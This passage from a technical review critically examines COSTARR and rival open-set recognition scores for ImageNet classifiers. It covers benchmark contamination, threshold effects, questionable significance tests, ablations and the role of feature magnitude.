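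Rabinowitz and colleagues couldn't fit COMBOOD into their own evaluation and copied its published AUROC figures for ResNet-50 instead:

| Unknown set | COMBOOD | COSTARR |
|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 0.871 | 0.931 |
| OpenImage-O | 0.866 | 0.910 |
| Textures | 0.970 | 0.905 |

The two groups may have used different trained weights and different selections of images, so small differences in this table wouldn't mean much. The 6.5-point gap on Textures is harder to explain that way. The nearest-neighbour distance alone reached 0.962 on Textures in Rajasekaran and colleagues' tables, so COMBOOD didn't need the early layers to do well there. F seems to contain more information about textures than COSTARR extracts by comparing each image with a single average per class.

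COMBOOD has no published OOSA, so even if it is much better at flagging textures, it may not be as much better for someone who also needs the known images classified. Textures is also a flawed unknown set because a fair number of its images show ImageNet classes.

### How the threshold data affect the result

In a second experiment, Rabinowitz and colleagues replaced the OpenImage-O images in the threshold data with 21K-P Hard, as Cruz and colleagues had done when they introduced PostMax. 21K-P Hard is the "hard" ImageNet set of Vaze and colleagues, whose classes are close to the known ones in ImageNet's category tree. The change had a large effect on ResNet-50. The table gives the OOSA with each source of unknown threshold images.

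| Method | Plants, OpenImage-O | Plants, 21K-P Hard | NINCO, OpenImage-O | NINCO, 21K-P Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.745 | 0.702 | 0.675 | 0.617 |
| PostMax | 0.762 | 0.571 | 0.623 | 0.452 |
| COSTARR | 0.804 | 0.718 | 0.693 | 0.627 |

PostMax lost 19 points on the plants although its scores didn't change, probably because the new threshold was so strict that it rejected most known images. A system that named 15% of known images correctly and rejected 99% of the plants would have an OOSA of 0.57. If it also rejected 97% of the NINCO images, it would score 0.45 there. Both figures match PostMax's results. A threshold can easily end up this strict when a score barely separates the hard unknowns from the known images, because rejecting almost everything already gives 50% accuracy on an even mixture of the two.

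COSTARR lost fewer points than PostMax and still came first on all four unknown sets with every network. The supplement's text lists ViT-H as an exception, but the accompanying table shows COSTARR ahead there too. An engineer could reasonably count the smaller loss as an advantage, but it also means that a lead in OOSA may come from a better ordering of the images, a threshold that transfers better, or both.

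### Known objects in the unknown sets

An unknown set is useful only if its images really are unknown. Bitterwolf and colleagues call an image unknown if no object from an ImageNet class is visible anywhere in it, including the background. They checked 400 random images from each of the popular unknown sets and counted those that did contain such an object, leaving out unclear cases.

| Unknown set | Share showing a known class |
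|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| Textures, without four overlapping categories | 20.0% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| 21K-P Hard | 41.6% |
| 21K-P Easy | 53.4% |
| Places | 59.5% |

They distinguish two kinds of this contamination. In categorical contamination, a whole class in the unknown set overlaps with a known one. Places, for example, has a class called "hayfield", and ImageNet has one called "hay". Incidental contamination affects individual images. Some images in the striped category of Textures show zebras, and an image labelled "table knife" may also show a plate. Zebras and plates are both ImageNet classes.

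Wang and colleagues removed four texture categories, such as "honeycombed", before they tested ViM, but a fifth of the remaining images still showed known classes. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore built NINCO. They picked 64 classes, more than half of them animals and other organisms from the Species collection, and inspected every image themselves. Because nobody can remember all 1,000 class names, they viewed each image beside a network's top five predictions as a reminder. They discarded any image that showed a known object and any image they weren't sure about.

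They also applied the class definitions strictly. They excluded photographs of Sumatran orangutans because the ImageNet class has the plain label "orangutan", even though its scientific name refers only to the Bornean species. They allowed northern elephant seals because they aren't sea lions.

Rabinowitz and colleagues cite this work when they choose their unknown sets, but they contradict themselves about OpenImage-O. They first say that it has no significant overlap with ImageNet, and in the next paragraph they say that it has 20% overlap. The first statement is the accurate one, because Bitterwolf and colleagues found 4.9% overlap in a sample of 400, which could be off by a couple of points but not by 15. The 20% may come from ImageNet-O, which has a similar name and a figure of 20.2%.

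The reported contamination of 20% for Textures is correct for the images used in the experiment. The full collection has 47 categories of 120 images each and a contamination of 25.6%. Removing the four overlapping categories leaves 5,160 images, which matches the figure of about 5,100 in the experiment.

Contamination puts a limit on what a correct system can score. Suppose a perfect open-set system accepts and names every image with a known object. On Textures it would accept a fifth of the "unknown" images, and each of these would count as an error. If it also gave them scores typical of known images, it would rank them correctly against known images only half of the time, so its AUROC would be

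0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90

COMBOOD's 0.970 is above this limit, so the method must have given low scores to many of the contaminated images, perhaps because a close-up of a zebra's stripes looks little like an ordinary photograph of a zebra. Giving such images low scores is good OOD detection but not necessarily good open-set recognition. COSTARR also exceeded the limit, slightly on ResNet-50 and by nearly five points on Hiera-H, so the Textures results are weak evidence about either method.

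Contamination tends to lower the measured performance of better detectors more. In one example from Bitterwolf and colleagues, a vision transformer confidently identified oranges in the background of a picture of a flying fox, which the standard evaluation counts as a failure. A ResNet-50 classified the same animal as a squirrel monkey, but with low confidence, so it rejected the picture and this counted as a success. When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the contaminated images from Places, the share of unknown images that a transformer wrongly accepted fell by about 20 percentage points with MSP and about 26 with the Mahalanobis distance.

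### Unknown sets on which COSTARR falls behind

Rabinowitz and colleagues reported results on the four heavily contaminated sets in the supplement, not in their main results. These sets are Places, SUN (another collection of scenes), 21K-P Easy and 21K-P Hard. Across the 20 combinations of set and network, PostMax had the highest OOSA in eight, COSTARR in six, MSP in five (all on 21K-P Hard) and NNGuide in one. The largest gap on 21K-P Hard was with ConvNeXtV2-H, where MSP scored 0.648 and COSTARR 0.565.

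They attribute these losses to known objects that the datasets label as unknown. To check this, they took the Places and SUN images that PostMax rejected and COSTARR accepted on ViT-H. For each image, they found the closest ImageNet training image of the predicted class. All of these Places images, and nearly all of the SUN images, overlapped visibly with the training images.

For Places, the explanation is convincing. The COSTARR evaluation follows the protocol of Cruz and colleagues, who used 10,000 Places images and 10,000 known images. If 59.5% of the Places images show known classes, a perfect system would reject only the other 40.5%, and its OOSA would be about 0.70. PostMax scored between 0.75 and 0.78 on the four newer networks, so it must have rejected many Places images of known classes. COSTARR also scored above 0.70 on those networks, and in this range a higher score doesn't indicate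 a better open-set system.

The check provides only limited evidence. It covers the images on which COSTARR was marked wrong and PostMax right, but the images that COSTARR rejected and PostMax accepted might contain just as many known objects. Visual resemblance is also a loose criterion, because an unlisted species can closely resemble a listed one. The check also doesn't cover 21K-P Hard, the set on which COSTARR did worst relative to MSP.

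Another possible explanation for the 21K-P Hard result is that COSTARR is weaker on unknown classes close to known ones. Their feature vectors may be too similar to a known class's average. Comparing the contaminated sets helps separate this effect from that of contamination. The table gives COSTARR's lead over MSP in percentage points, with the share of contaminated images in brackets.

| Network | Places (59.5%) | 21K-P Easy (53.4%) | 21K-P Hard (41.6%) |
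|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1.2 | 4.0 | −3.8 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 1.7 | 3.9 | −3.8 |
| ConvNeXtV2-H | −2.0 | −1.6 | −8.3 |
| ViT-H | 1.5 | 3.8 | −3.9 |
| Hiera-H | 1.9 | 4.5 | −1.0 |

COSTARR beat MSP on four of the five networks on each of the two more contaminated sets, but lost on all five on 21K-P Hard, where the unknown classes are close to the known ones. If only the share of contaminated images mattered, COSTARR should have done worst against MSP on Places and best on 21K-P Hard. Contamination could be the whole explanation only if the contaminated images also differ in kind between the sets. Some are easier to recognise than others. For example, a rainbow lorikeet filling the frame, which 21K-P Hard counts as unknown even though ImageNet has a class for lorikeets, is easier to recognise than a plate under a knife.

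COSTARR beat MSP on NINCO by 1.8 to 4.4 points, which is evidence against a general weakness on similar classes. NINCO includes Galápagos fur seals, which networks confuse with sea lions, and doughnuts, which they confuse with bagels. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that a transformer wrongly accepted 98% of the fur seals and 84% of the doughnuts, even with the detector that did best on NINCO overall. However, NINCO also contains many easier classes, and an average over all 64 classes could hide a loss on the closest ones. Scores for each class would show whether it does.

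The choice of threshold may also have contributed. Cruz and colleagues tested PostMax and MSP on 21K-P Hard with a threshold chosen on 21K-P Easy. On Hiera-H, MSP had the higher OOSA, 0.673 against 0.634, but PostMax had the higher AUROC, 0.77 against 0.73. PostMax ordered the images better but had the lower OOSA because the threshold was poorly placed. The same could be true of COSTARR, whose threshold was chosen on the varied photographs in OpenImage-O. Rabinowitz and colleagues report AUROC only for the four main sets, so their tables don't show whether COSTARR or MSP ordered the images in 21K-P Hard better.

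Cruz and colleagues describe 21K-P Hard as closer to fine-grained categorisation than to typical open-set recognition. That may be fair, but someone who sorts stream insects needs to make such fine distinctions. Bitterwolf and colleagues published the clean images from their samples of the contaminated sets, so it is possible to test directly whether contamination caused COSTARR's losses. About 230 of the 400 images they checked from 21K-P Hard should be usable. If COSTARR beat MSP on those, contamination would be the likely cause.

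None of these explanations accounts for the result on ConvNeXtV2-H, where COSTARR trailed PostMax on Places by 4.9 points, compared with 0.8 to 1.3 points on ConvNeXt-L and the two transformers. All the networks were tested on the same collections, so the contamination was presumably the same for each. COSTARR also had its smallest lead on the main sets with ConvNeXtV2-H, so it may suit this network less well.

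### The significance tests

Rabinowitz and colleagues support their ranking with very small p-values from the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. To compare COSTARR with PostMax on one network, they pair the two methods' OOSA scores for each batch of known images and each unknown set, which gives 15 pairs from five batches and three unknown sets. The test ranks the 15 differences by size, ignoring their signs, and adds up the ranks of those that favour COSTARR.

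If the two methods were equally good, each difference would be as likely to favour one as the other. There are 2¹⁵ = 32,768 possible patterns of signs, all equally likely. The strongest evidence the data can provide is that all 15 differences favour the same method, and the two-sided p-value is then

2 / 32,768 ≈ 0.00006

With 15 pairs, the exact test cannot give a p-value smaller than this, and the Bonferroni correction for multiple comparisons can only make it larger. Yet the supplement reports p-values of about 2 × 10⁻⁸ for COSTARR against PostMax on ResNet-50 and about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ against SCALE. In its table for the three least contaminated sets, 24 of the 25 p-values for single networks are below the limit.

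The test the paper describes can't produce these values. They may be left over from a t-test, which has no such limit because it uses the sizes of the differences instead of their ranks. Cruz and colleagues had used t-tests for PostMax, and one table caption in the COSTARR supplement still mentions t-tests.

Two tables also give the same five overall p-values for very different data, which is practically impossible without a copying error. One table combines the three least contaminated sets, with 75 pairs over all the networks. The other adds Textures and the four contaminated sets, for a total of 200 pairs. Four of the p-values are also too small for an exact test on 75 pairs, where the smallest possible value is about 5 × 10⁻²³.

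Even correct p-values would need careful interpretation, because the five batches contain different known images but share the same network, threshold and unknown images. Rabinowitz and colleagues switched to the Wilcoxon test because reusing data violates the independence that a t-test needs, but the Wilcoxon test also assumes independent pairs. Repeating the comparison on new batches mostly shows that the result doesn't depend on which ImageNet photographs are in the test. It provides little evidence about new kinds of unknown image or new networks. If each network counted as one independent trial, five wins out of five would have a two-sided p-value of 1/16, or 0.0625.

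COSTARR's first place in all 20 combinations on the main sets doesn't depend on any of these tests. A three-point lead on NINCO is also well above the variation between batches, since Cruz and colleagues found standard deviations below 0.005 with a very similar procedure. The tests would matter most for leads of a fraction of a point, as on ConvNeXtV2-H, but the published p-values aren't reliable there.

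Rabinowitz and colleagues write that COSTARR was never statistically worse than another method, but their p-values can't support that claim when the contaminated sets are included. For ConvNeXtV2-H on all eight unknown sets, they report a p-value of 0.0014 for the difference between COSTARR and PostMax, and count it among their significant results. However, PostMax has the higher average there, 0.764 against 0.751, and its leads on the four contaminated sets are larger than COSTARR's on the other four. If the difference is significant, it therefore favours PostMax.

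## Whether the attenuated features cause the gain

COSTARR could beat MaxLogit for reasons unrelated to small weights. Besides using F, it compares each image with the average of its predicted class, and it uses the whole pattern of entries in H, while MaxLogit uses only their sum. Either difference might explain the better scores.

Rabinowitz and colleagues tried to separate the causes with an ablation, in which they removed parts of COSTARR and measured the effect on AUOSCR. Three variants leave out the normalised logit and use only a similarity to the class averages, computed from H, from F or from both joined together. Another variant keeps the joined similarity but multiplies it by the largest softmax probability instead of the logit. These are the AUOSCR values on NINCO, with MaxLogit and PostMax for comparison:

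| Score | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXtV2-H | Hiera-H |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxLogit | 0.625 | 0.735 | 0.706 |
| PostMax | 0.624 | 0.773 | 0.784 |
| H only, no logit | 0.365 | 0.772 | 0.807 |
| F only, no logit | 0.681 | 0.773 | 0.809 |
| F and H, no logit | 0.690 | 0.775 | 0.809 |
| F and H, with softmax | 0.693 | 0.778 | 0.807 |
| COSTARR | 0.699 | 0.782 | 0.812 |

F alone accounts for most of COSTARR's lead over PostMax on two of the three networks, with 5.7 of the 7.5 points on ResNet-50 and 2.5 of the 2.8 on Hiera-H. On ConvNeXtV2-H, F alone only ties with PostMax, and most of COSTARR's small lead comes from the logit. Across all 12 combinations of the three networks with the four main unknown sets, F alone beat PostMax 11 times and tied once, which is good support for the advice to use F.

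Adding H to F raised AUOSCR by 0.9 to 2.5 points on ResNet-50, but by no more than 0.3 on ConvNeXtV2-H and 0.1 on Hiera-H. Including the logit usually helped a little more. The two exceptions were ResNet-50 with Textures, where the logit lowered the joined similarity's score from 0.756 to 0.755, and ConvNeXtV2-H with OpenImage-O, where it lowered the score from 0.833 to 0.831. Rabinowitz and colleagues' claim that every variant did worse than COSTARR is therefore slightly too strong, though differences this small hardly matter.

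### H does almost as well as F

The results for H alone count against the claim that small weights cause the problem. If these weights suppress the information that would show an image is unknown, a similarity computed from H, after the weights are applied, should perform clearly worse than one computed from F. On ConvNeXtV2-H and Hiera-H, the two similarities scored within 0.3 points of each other on every unknown set.

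The comparison with MaxLogit is more informative because MaxLogit uses the same H. On Hiera-H, AUOSCR on NINCO rises from 0.706 for MaxLogit to 0.807 for the similarity in H, and switching to F adds only another 0.002. Almost all of the improvement is therefore available after attenuation. On this network, MaxLogit seems to do worse mainly because it adds up the entries of H regardless of whether their pattern is normal for the class.

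ResNet-50 gives the opposite result. H alone scored 0.365, far below F alone and even below MaxLogit. The low score looks like strong evidence that attenuation destroys information, although the variant may have failed for another reason.

### Naming errors in the ablation

The variants without the logit also pick the class whose average is most similar to the image, rather than the class with the largest logit. A variant can therefore have a low AUOSCR because it misclassifies images, even if it separates known from unknown well.

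H is especially prone to this because every class has its own version of it. Take the network with beetle weights (1, 0.8, 0.02, 0.01) and mayfly weights (0, 0, 1, 0.5), and suppose the average mayfly has F = (1, 1, 3, 0.1). A beetle photograph with F = (3.5, 1.5, 0.4, 0) has a beetle logit of 4.708 and a mayfly logit of only 0.4. These are its cosine similarities to the two class averages:

| Similarity computed from | Beetle | Mayfly |
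|---|---|---|
| F | 0.98 | 0.49 |
| H | 0.987 | 0.9999 |

With H, the beetle is labelled a mayfly. The mayfly weights remove everything except a trace of the filament feature. That trace points in almost exactly the same direction as the mayfly average, so their cosine similarity is high no matter how faint the trace is.

Something like this probably happened on ResNet-50. COSTARR reached an AUOSCR of 0.773 with this network on the iNaturalist plants, so the network's labels must be right for at least 77.3% of the known images. If the variant with H alone had used those labels, its AUOSCR of 0.365 on NINCO would imply an AUROC of at most 0.365 + 0.227, or 0.592. Either H barely separates known images from unknown ones on this network, or the variant mislabelled a large share of the known images. Rabinowitz and colleagues suggest that H is weaker in ResNet-50 and that F may help by separating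 the classes better, which would also partly be an effect on labelling. Accuracy and AUROC for each variant would show which explanation is right.

The same problem affects the smaller differences. F alone might reject unknowns as well as COSTARR does and still lose a point or two because the nearest class average predicts the label less accurately than the largest logit. Only the variant with softmax keeps COSTARR's labels, since softmax doesn't change which class ranks first. The logit did better than softmax in all 12 combinations, by 0.4 to 3.0 points. This is evidence for preserving the overall size of the logits, but it has little to do with small weights.

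A useful variant that multiplies the normalised logit by a similarity computed from F alone is missing. Because the logit comes from H, this score would already combine information from before and after attenuation. If it matched COSTARR, the advice to use both kinds of information would still hold, but H would not be needed in the similarity. A match is quite likely on networks with small weights, because joining H to F then hardly changes the cosine.

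### An experiment that would isolate attenuation

The causal claim is about the features with small absolute weights for the predicted class, and no variant removes only those. A direct test would fix the predicted class as the one with the largest logit, sort the features by their absolute weight for that class, and split them into a low-weight half and a high-weight half. It would then compare each half of F with the class average. Because the labels would be fixed, AUROC would measure only rejection.

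If attenuation hides the evidence, the low-weight half should separate known from unknown images even when their largest logits are nearly equal and MaxLogit therefore can't distinguish them. As a control, the experimenter could choose the "low-weight" features using the weights of a randomly chosen other class, while still comparing them with the average of the predicted class. If this worked equally well, the predicted class's small weights would not be what makes those features informative.

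The experiment should use both cosine similarity and a measure like GHOST's, which counts standard deviations, because cosine similarity ignores the lengths of the vectors. In the earlier example, the unlisted animal's low-weight features are (3, 2.5) and the average beetle's are (0.2, 0.1). The first vector is about 17 times longer, but the two point in nearly the same direction, so their cosine similarity is 0.97. A cosine restricted to the low-weight half would therefore almost entirely miss the filaments and the sand case, while a measure like GHOST's would catch both.

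### Directions that matter little to any class

In *Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Zöngür, Hesse and Roth (2025) come close to this experiment but split F differently. They apply singular value decomposition to the last-layer weight matrix, which yields perpendicular directions in feature space, ordered by how strongly they affect the logits as a whole. They call the part of F along the strong directions decisive and the rest, including the null space, insignificant. They place the boundary so that the two parts have about the same average length in training images.

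For each part, they measured the average cosine similarity between a test image and its most similar images in a sample of the training set. The network was a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The "near" unknowns were NINCO and the hard ImageNet classes of Vaze and colleagues, and the "far" unknowns were iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O. The table gives the average AUROC in percent, with the energy score for comparison.

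| Score | Near unknowns | Far unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity in the decisive part | 70.2 | 76.3 |
| Similarity in all of F | 71.8 | 87.8 |
| Similarity in the insignificant part | 67.5 | 92.7 |
| Energy | 75.9 | 89.5 |

The part of F that has little effect on the classifier's output was the best of the four at detecting far unknowns and the worst at detecting near ones. It seems to be more sensitive to unusual kinds of pictures than to new kinds of objects in ordinary pictures, and open-set recognition depends on detecting those new objects. The energy score, which uses only the logits, beat all three similarities on the near unknowns.

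Small weights contribute little to the result on far unknowns. Zöngür and colleagues reached an AUROC of 92.2% for far unknowns and 66.4% for near ones using only the exact null space. Adding directions with a weak effect on the logits raised these figures by 0.5 and 1.1 points. Their explanation also differs from the attenuation hypothesis. They argue that training leaves these directions almost unchanged, so the network behaves there much as it did with its random starting weights, and random networks can produce useful features. Rabinowitz and colleagues instead mean features that the network learned for recognising other classes.

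The split therefore can't settle the question. Tail filaments have a small weight for beetles but a large one for mayflies, so they would fall mostly in the decisive part. The results show that directions ignored by every class are a poor guide to new classes, at least on this network and with this measure, but not whether features ignored by one class are any better.

The pattern also varies between networks. On MobileNetV2, a smaller network, the insignificant part alone had an average AUROC of 76.2% over four far sets, below the energy score's 84.9%. It reached 96.4% on Textures but 70.4% on iNaturalist.

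A related score, ClaFR, uses the strong directions instead. In *Frustratingly Easy Feature Reconstruction for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) scale F to length 1 and measure how much of it lies along the directions that make up about 90% of the total of the singular values. A short projection suggests an unknown image. On ResNet-50, ClaFR's average AUROC over five unknown sets was 89.3%, compared with 86.0% for energy. The method needs only the network's weights, not its training images.

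ClaFR shows that it can be hard to tell the two hypotheses apart from a score's performance. F has length 1, so the squared lengths of its strong and weak parts add up to 1. The same short projection onto the strong directions can therefore be read as missing familiar features or as extra activity in the directions the classifier ignores.

### Changing the last-layer weights

Another way to learn what small weights do is to alter them. If large features overwhelm the small weights and cause false acceptances, removing those weights should improve detection. In *DICE*, Sun and Li (2021) removed most of the last-layer weights and tested detection on unknown images from other datasets. The average AUROC on ResNet-50 rose from 86.2% for energy to 90.8%. In *Catalyst*, Hassan, Ngo and colleagues (2026) later found gains of 2 to 4 points on four ImageNet networks.

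Small weights are an unlikely cause of that gain, at least on the unknown sets that Sun and Li tested. When they removed the 70% of weights closest to zero, AUROC was 87.1%, only 0.9 points above the energy score with all the weights. DICE, which removed the 70% with the lowest average contributions, gained 4.6 points. Sun and Li attribute the difference to large negative weights, which DICE removes and the other procedure keeps.

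This leaves the main part of the attenuation hypothesis open, because a feature can carry useful information even if it contributes nothing to the logit. In another test, they built logits from only the lowest contributions and set the threshold to accept 95% of known images. The system then also accepted 91.9% of unknown images with CIFAR-10 as the known set and 99.7% with CIFAR-100. This result does not rule out useful information in features that contribute nothing, because the lowest contributions are the most negative ones, not those near zero. The test also added the contributions up instead of comparing them with their usual values.

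Sun and Li think DICE strengthens the familiarity hypothesis because it keeps the weights of each class's main features and still detects unknown images. This is a reasonable description of their score, but it isn't evidence about what F could add.

*WeiPer* goes the other way and gives the ignored features some influence. Granz, Heurich and Landgraf (2024), in *WeiPer*, add random noise to each class's weight vector:

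W̃_j = W_j + δ · ‖W_j‖ · η/‖η‖

where η is a random vector and δ sets the length of the noise relative to the weights. A feature with a weight near zero now gets a random weight, so an unusual value can change the result. Granz and colleagues repeat this many times and average the MSP of the perturbed logits. On ResNet-50, AUROC rose from 76.0% to 77.7% for near unknowns and from 85.2% to 89.3% for far ones. The best value of δ for this score was about 4, which turns the vectors roughly 76 degrees away from the original weights.

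F evidently contains information that MSP doesn't use, but that information isn't spread evenly over all directions. Granz and colleagues also tested random directions unrelated to the class weights, using a different score that compares the distribution of projected values with the training average. For near unknowns, AUROC fell from 90.5% to 69.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 76.7% to 70.7% on CIFAR-100. The noise in *WeiPer* changes both large and small weights and adds components in the null space, so its success can't be attributed to any one of these changes. Adding noise only to the small weights would be a simple way to narrow down the cause.

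The network may lose some information before it produces F. In many convolutional networks, each feature is the average of a channel, a grid of activations that covers the picture. Hassan and colleagues argue that this average discards useful details, such as the highest activation in the grid. They take one statistic for every channel, such as the maximum, cap its value, add up the capped values and multiply the energy score by the total. On a small ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, AUROC rose from 83.5% to 87.5% with the channel averages and to 89.4% with the maxima, which fits their argument.

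On ImageNet with ResNet-50, however, the averages did slightly better than the maxima, raising AUROC from 87.1% to 93.2%. The averages are the entries of F, and the sum weights them equally, whatever the predicted class. Multiplying a logit-based score by an unweighted summary of F was enough for a gain of 6 points, using neither a similarity involving H nor class averages. The unknown images came from other datasets, though, and Hassan and colleagues report only marginal gains over SCALE with CIFAR-10 as the known set and CIFAR-100 as the unknown set. Their method also relies on unknown images having weaker features overall, whereas Cruz and colleagues justified PostMax by finding that unknown images tend to have larger features.

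## Whether unknown inputs produce smaller or larger features

There are measurements to support both Hassan and colleagues' assumption about feature magnitude and the opposite one behind PostMax.

Dietterich and Guyer cite the smaller feature magnitudes of unknown classes as evidence for the familiarity hypothesis. In one experiment they describe, Vaze and colleagues trained a network on six CIFAR-10 classes and tracked the average feature magnitude during training. Images of the other four classes ended up with much smaller magnitudes than images of the six training classes. Tack and colleagues had seen this in 2020 in a network trained without class labels, so the effect doesn't seem to require a classifier.

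Dietterich and Guyer also reproduce plots in which the known classes form clusters and the unknown images gather between them, near the centre. Images in that position usually have shorter feature vectors. For example, the point halfway between clusters at (4, 0) and (0, 4) is (2, 2), which has a length of about 2.8 instead of 4. But the plots reduce many dimensions to two, so they are weaker evidence than measured lengths.

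Cruz and colleagues report "the exact opposite" for modern networks trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. To illustrate this, they took 20 known images of one class and, from each of five unknown sets, 20 images that ViT-H had assigned to that class.

| Images | Average magnitude | Average logit divided by magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Known | 3.48 | 2.64 |
| Unknown, five sets | 5.26 to 5.92 | 1.49 to 1.84 |

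Multiplying the two averages for each set gives a rough logit of 9.2 for the known images and 8.2 to 10.0 for the unknown ones. MaxLogit could hardly separate these groups, although the ratio could. These figures cover only one class out of a thousand, and the paper's supplement discusses the finding without giving magnitudes for other classes. *SmoothOperator* (2026), a paper on recognising closely related classes, still gives larger feature magnitudes for unknown inputs in large-scale models as the reason for PostMax's division.

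In the COSTARR paper, Rabinowitz and colleagues see no consistent pattern. They point to another plot by Vaze and colleagues, in which unknown images have larger magnitudes than some known classes and smaller magnitudes than others. A magnitude of 5 could then be normal for one class and suspicious for another, so they argue for modeling each class separately. They do this in GHOST, where they assume only that unknown images have unusual magnitudes, and cite both a study that found smaller magnitudes and the PostMax paper.

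### When dividing by the magnitude helps

Suppose a known image has a logit of 9 and an unknown image has a logit of 8. PostMax divides each by its feature magnitude:

Unknown image longer: 9/3 = 3.00 for the known image, 8/4 = 2.00 for the unknown one

Unknown image shorter: 9/4 = 2.25 for the known image, 8/3 = 2.67 for the unknown one

Division widens the relative gap in the first case and reverses the order in the second. Cruz and colleagues acknowledge this in their supplement and suggest multiplying instead if a preliminary test shows that unknown images have smaller magnitudes in a particular network. That test requires a sample of unknown images, but PostMax's fitting step does not.

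The average magnitude may not be enough to choose between MaxLogit and dividing the logit by the magnitude, because magnitudes also vary among known images. For example, two known images might have magnitudes of 2 and 6 and the same ratio of logit to magnitude, 2.25, so their logits are 4.5 and 13.5. An unknown image with a magnitude of 3 and a ratio of 2 has a logit of 6. Its magnitude is below the known average of 4, yet MaxLogit ranks it above the first known image. Division leaves only the ratios, so it correctly ranks the unknown image below both known images.

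Results on the same network can also differ between unknown sets. These are the AUROC values that Rabinowitz and colleagues measured on the pretrained ResNet-50:

| Unknown set | MaxLogit | PostMax |
|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants | 0.804 | 0.882 |
| OpenImage-O | 0.777 | 0.862 |
| Textures | 0.714 | 0.852 |
| NINCO | 0.729 | 0.722 |

PostMax produced a large gain on plants but a small loss on NINCO. On the four newer networks, however, division raised AUROC on NINCO by 4.4 to 8.6 points.

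### Training that sets the magnitude

Some training methods control feature magnitude directly using sample unknowns, which are images from extra classes that stand in for the unknown inputs the model may encounter later. Van den Bergh and colleagues compared three such methods with ordinary training and the reciprocal-point method, both of which use only known classes.

Objectosphere, which Dhamija, Günther and Boult introduced in 2018, adds a penalty based on the squared magnitude:

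known image: λ · max(0, ξ − ‖F‖²)

sample unknown: λ · ‖F‖²

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty, and ξ is the smallest squared feature magnitude that a known image can have without a penalty. Training therefore makes the features of known images larger and shrinks those of sample unknowns toward zero.

Outlier Exposure, from Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2019), has a similar effect without an explicit magnitude term. It trains the network to give every known class the same probability on examples of unknowns. Equal probabilities require equal logits, which a feature vector of zeros produces if the biases are equal. Objectosphere includes a nearly identical term alongside its magnitude penalty.

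The K+1-class classifier adds a "none of these" output and trains it on the sample unknowns like any other class. Van den Bergh and colleagues computed the rejection score from the known classes alone. The extra output can still lower MSP at test time because the probabilities sum to 1, so a high probability for "none of these" leaves little for the known classes.

*Open-Set Face Recognition with Maximal Entropy and Objectosphere Loss* (2023) shows that the magnitude penalty can work as intended. Feature magnitudes from a standard face network overlapped considerably among known people, unknown people and false detections in the background. A small added network trained with Objectosphere reduced the overlap between known and unknown people. Magnitudes for the false detections peaked near zero but still spread over the whole range.

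### Magnitude collapse

The penalty can also harm known classes. Suppose the sample unknowns include an unlisted beetle that looks much like a listed one. Training shrinks the unlisted beetle's features, and because the same layers compute both beetles' features, the listed beetle's shrink too. Its feature vector moves toward zero and overlaps with those of unknown images and of other known classes whose features have shrunk. The network then misclassifies the listed beetle or gives it a score too low to accept. Van den Bergh and colleagues call this magnitude collapse. A postprocessor can't undo it, because the overlap is already present in F.

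The effect also appeared with handwriting. The known classes were the ten digits, the sample unknowns were the letters a to m, and the test unknowns were n to z. The digit 1 can look like an "i" or an "l", and 9 can look like a "g" or a "q". With Outlier Exposure and Objectosphere, the feature magnitudes of both digits shrank toward zero. The table gives the percentage of each digit's images that the system accepted and named correctly, with the range across postprocessors.

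| Training | Digit 1 | Digit 9 | Other digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.1–97.6 | 89.5–91.9 | 86.7–97.9 |
| K+1 classes | 67.0–94.8 | 92.4–95.6 | 95.2–99.5 |
| Outlier Exposure | 65.7–86.6 | 94.2–97.2 | 96.7–99.8 |
| Objectosphere | 58.1–88.7 | 93.6–95.3 | 97.7–99.6 |

The digit 1 fits their account, but 9 did better under all three methods than under ordinary training, even though its features had shrunk. The K+1-class classifier also fell to 67.0% on the digit 1 with one postprocessor. They overlook this result and give 83.8% as the minimum for methods that don't manipulate magnitude. Some loss on this digit is probably unavoidable, since a system that learns to reject a plain vertical stroke as an "l" will also reject some 1s.

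The K+1-class classifier avoids the collapse itself because it needs long feature vectors for the sample unknowns. Training pushes the probability of the extra output toward 1, which takes a large gap between its logit and the others. Let C be the number of outputs and d the gap between the two largest logits divided by ‖F‖. With no biases, the largest probability is certain to exceed 1 − ε if

‖F‖ > (log((1 − ε)/ε) + log(C − 1)) / d

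With 101 outputs and d = 0.5, a magnitude above (2.20 + 4.61)/0.5, or 13.6, is always enough to reach a target probability of 90%. A smaller magnitude may also be enough, but not one below 2.20/0.5, or 4.4. Van den Bergh and colleagues unexpectedly found that sample unknowns and real unknowns still had smaller magnitudes than known images in these networks, as they did after ordinary training.

### Five training methods and five postprocessors

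Van den Bergh and colleagues combined each training method with MSP, MaxLogit, OpenMax, PostMax and GHOST. They did not test COSTARR. They trained every network from scratch to rule out pretraining on the unknown classes.

The small tests, CIFAR+10 and CIFAR+50, have four known classes from CIFAR-10 and 10 or 50 unknown classes from CIFAR-100. An equal number of other CIFAR-100 classes serve as sample unknowns. The large tests, P1 to P3, divide ImageNet classes into known classes, sample unknowns and real unknowns. These three groups become more alike from P1 to P3, as measured by ImageNet's category tree. The table gives AUROC in percent after ordinary training.

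| Test | MSP | MaxLogit | PostMax | GHOST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR+10 | 93.7 | 96.6 | 94.7 | 95.1 |
| CIFAR+50 | 91.6 | 94.5 | 92.3 | 91.8 |
| P1 | 95.3 | 98.5 | 98.0 | 99.1 |
| P2 | 80.1 | 87.8 | 88.2 | 88.9 |
| P3 | 86.4 | 87.7 | 88.7 | 88.6 |

Unknown images had smaller feature magnitudes in these networks, so PostMax should have done worse than MaxLogit on every test. It did worse on the small tests and P1, but slightly better on P2 and P3. One possible reason is that magnitudes also vary among known images, as in the numerical example above, though van den Bergh and colleagues didn't test this. They also added 1 to PostMax's denominator, which slightly favours features with larger magnitudes.

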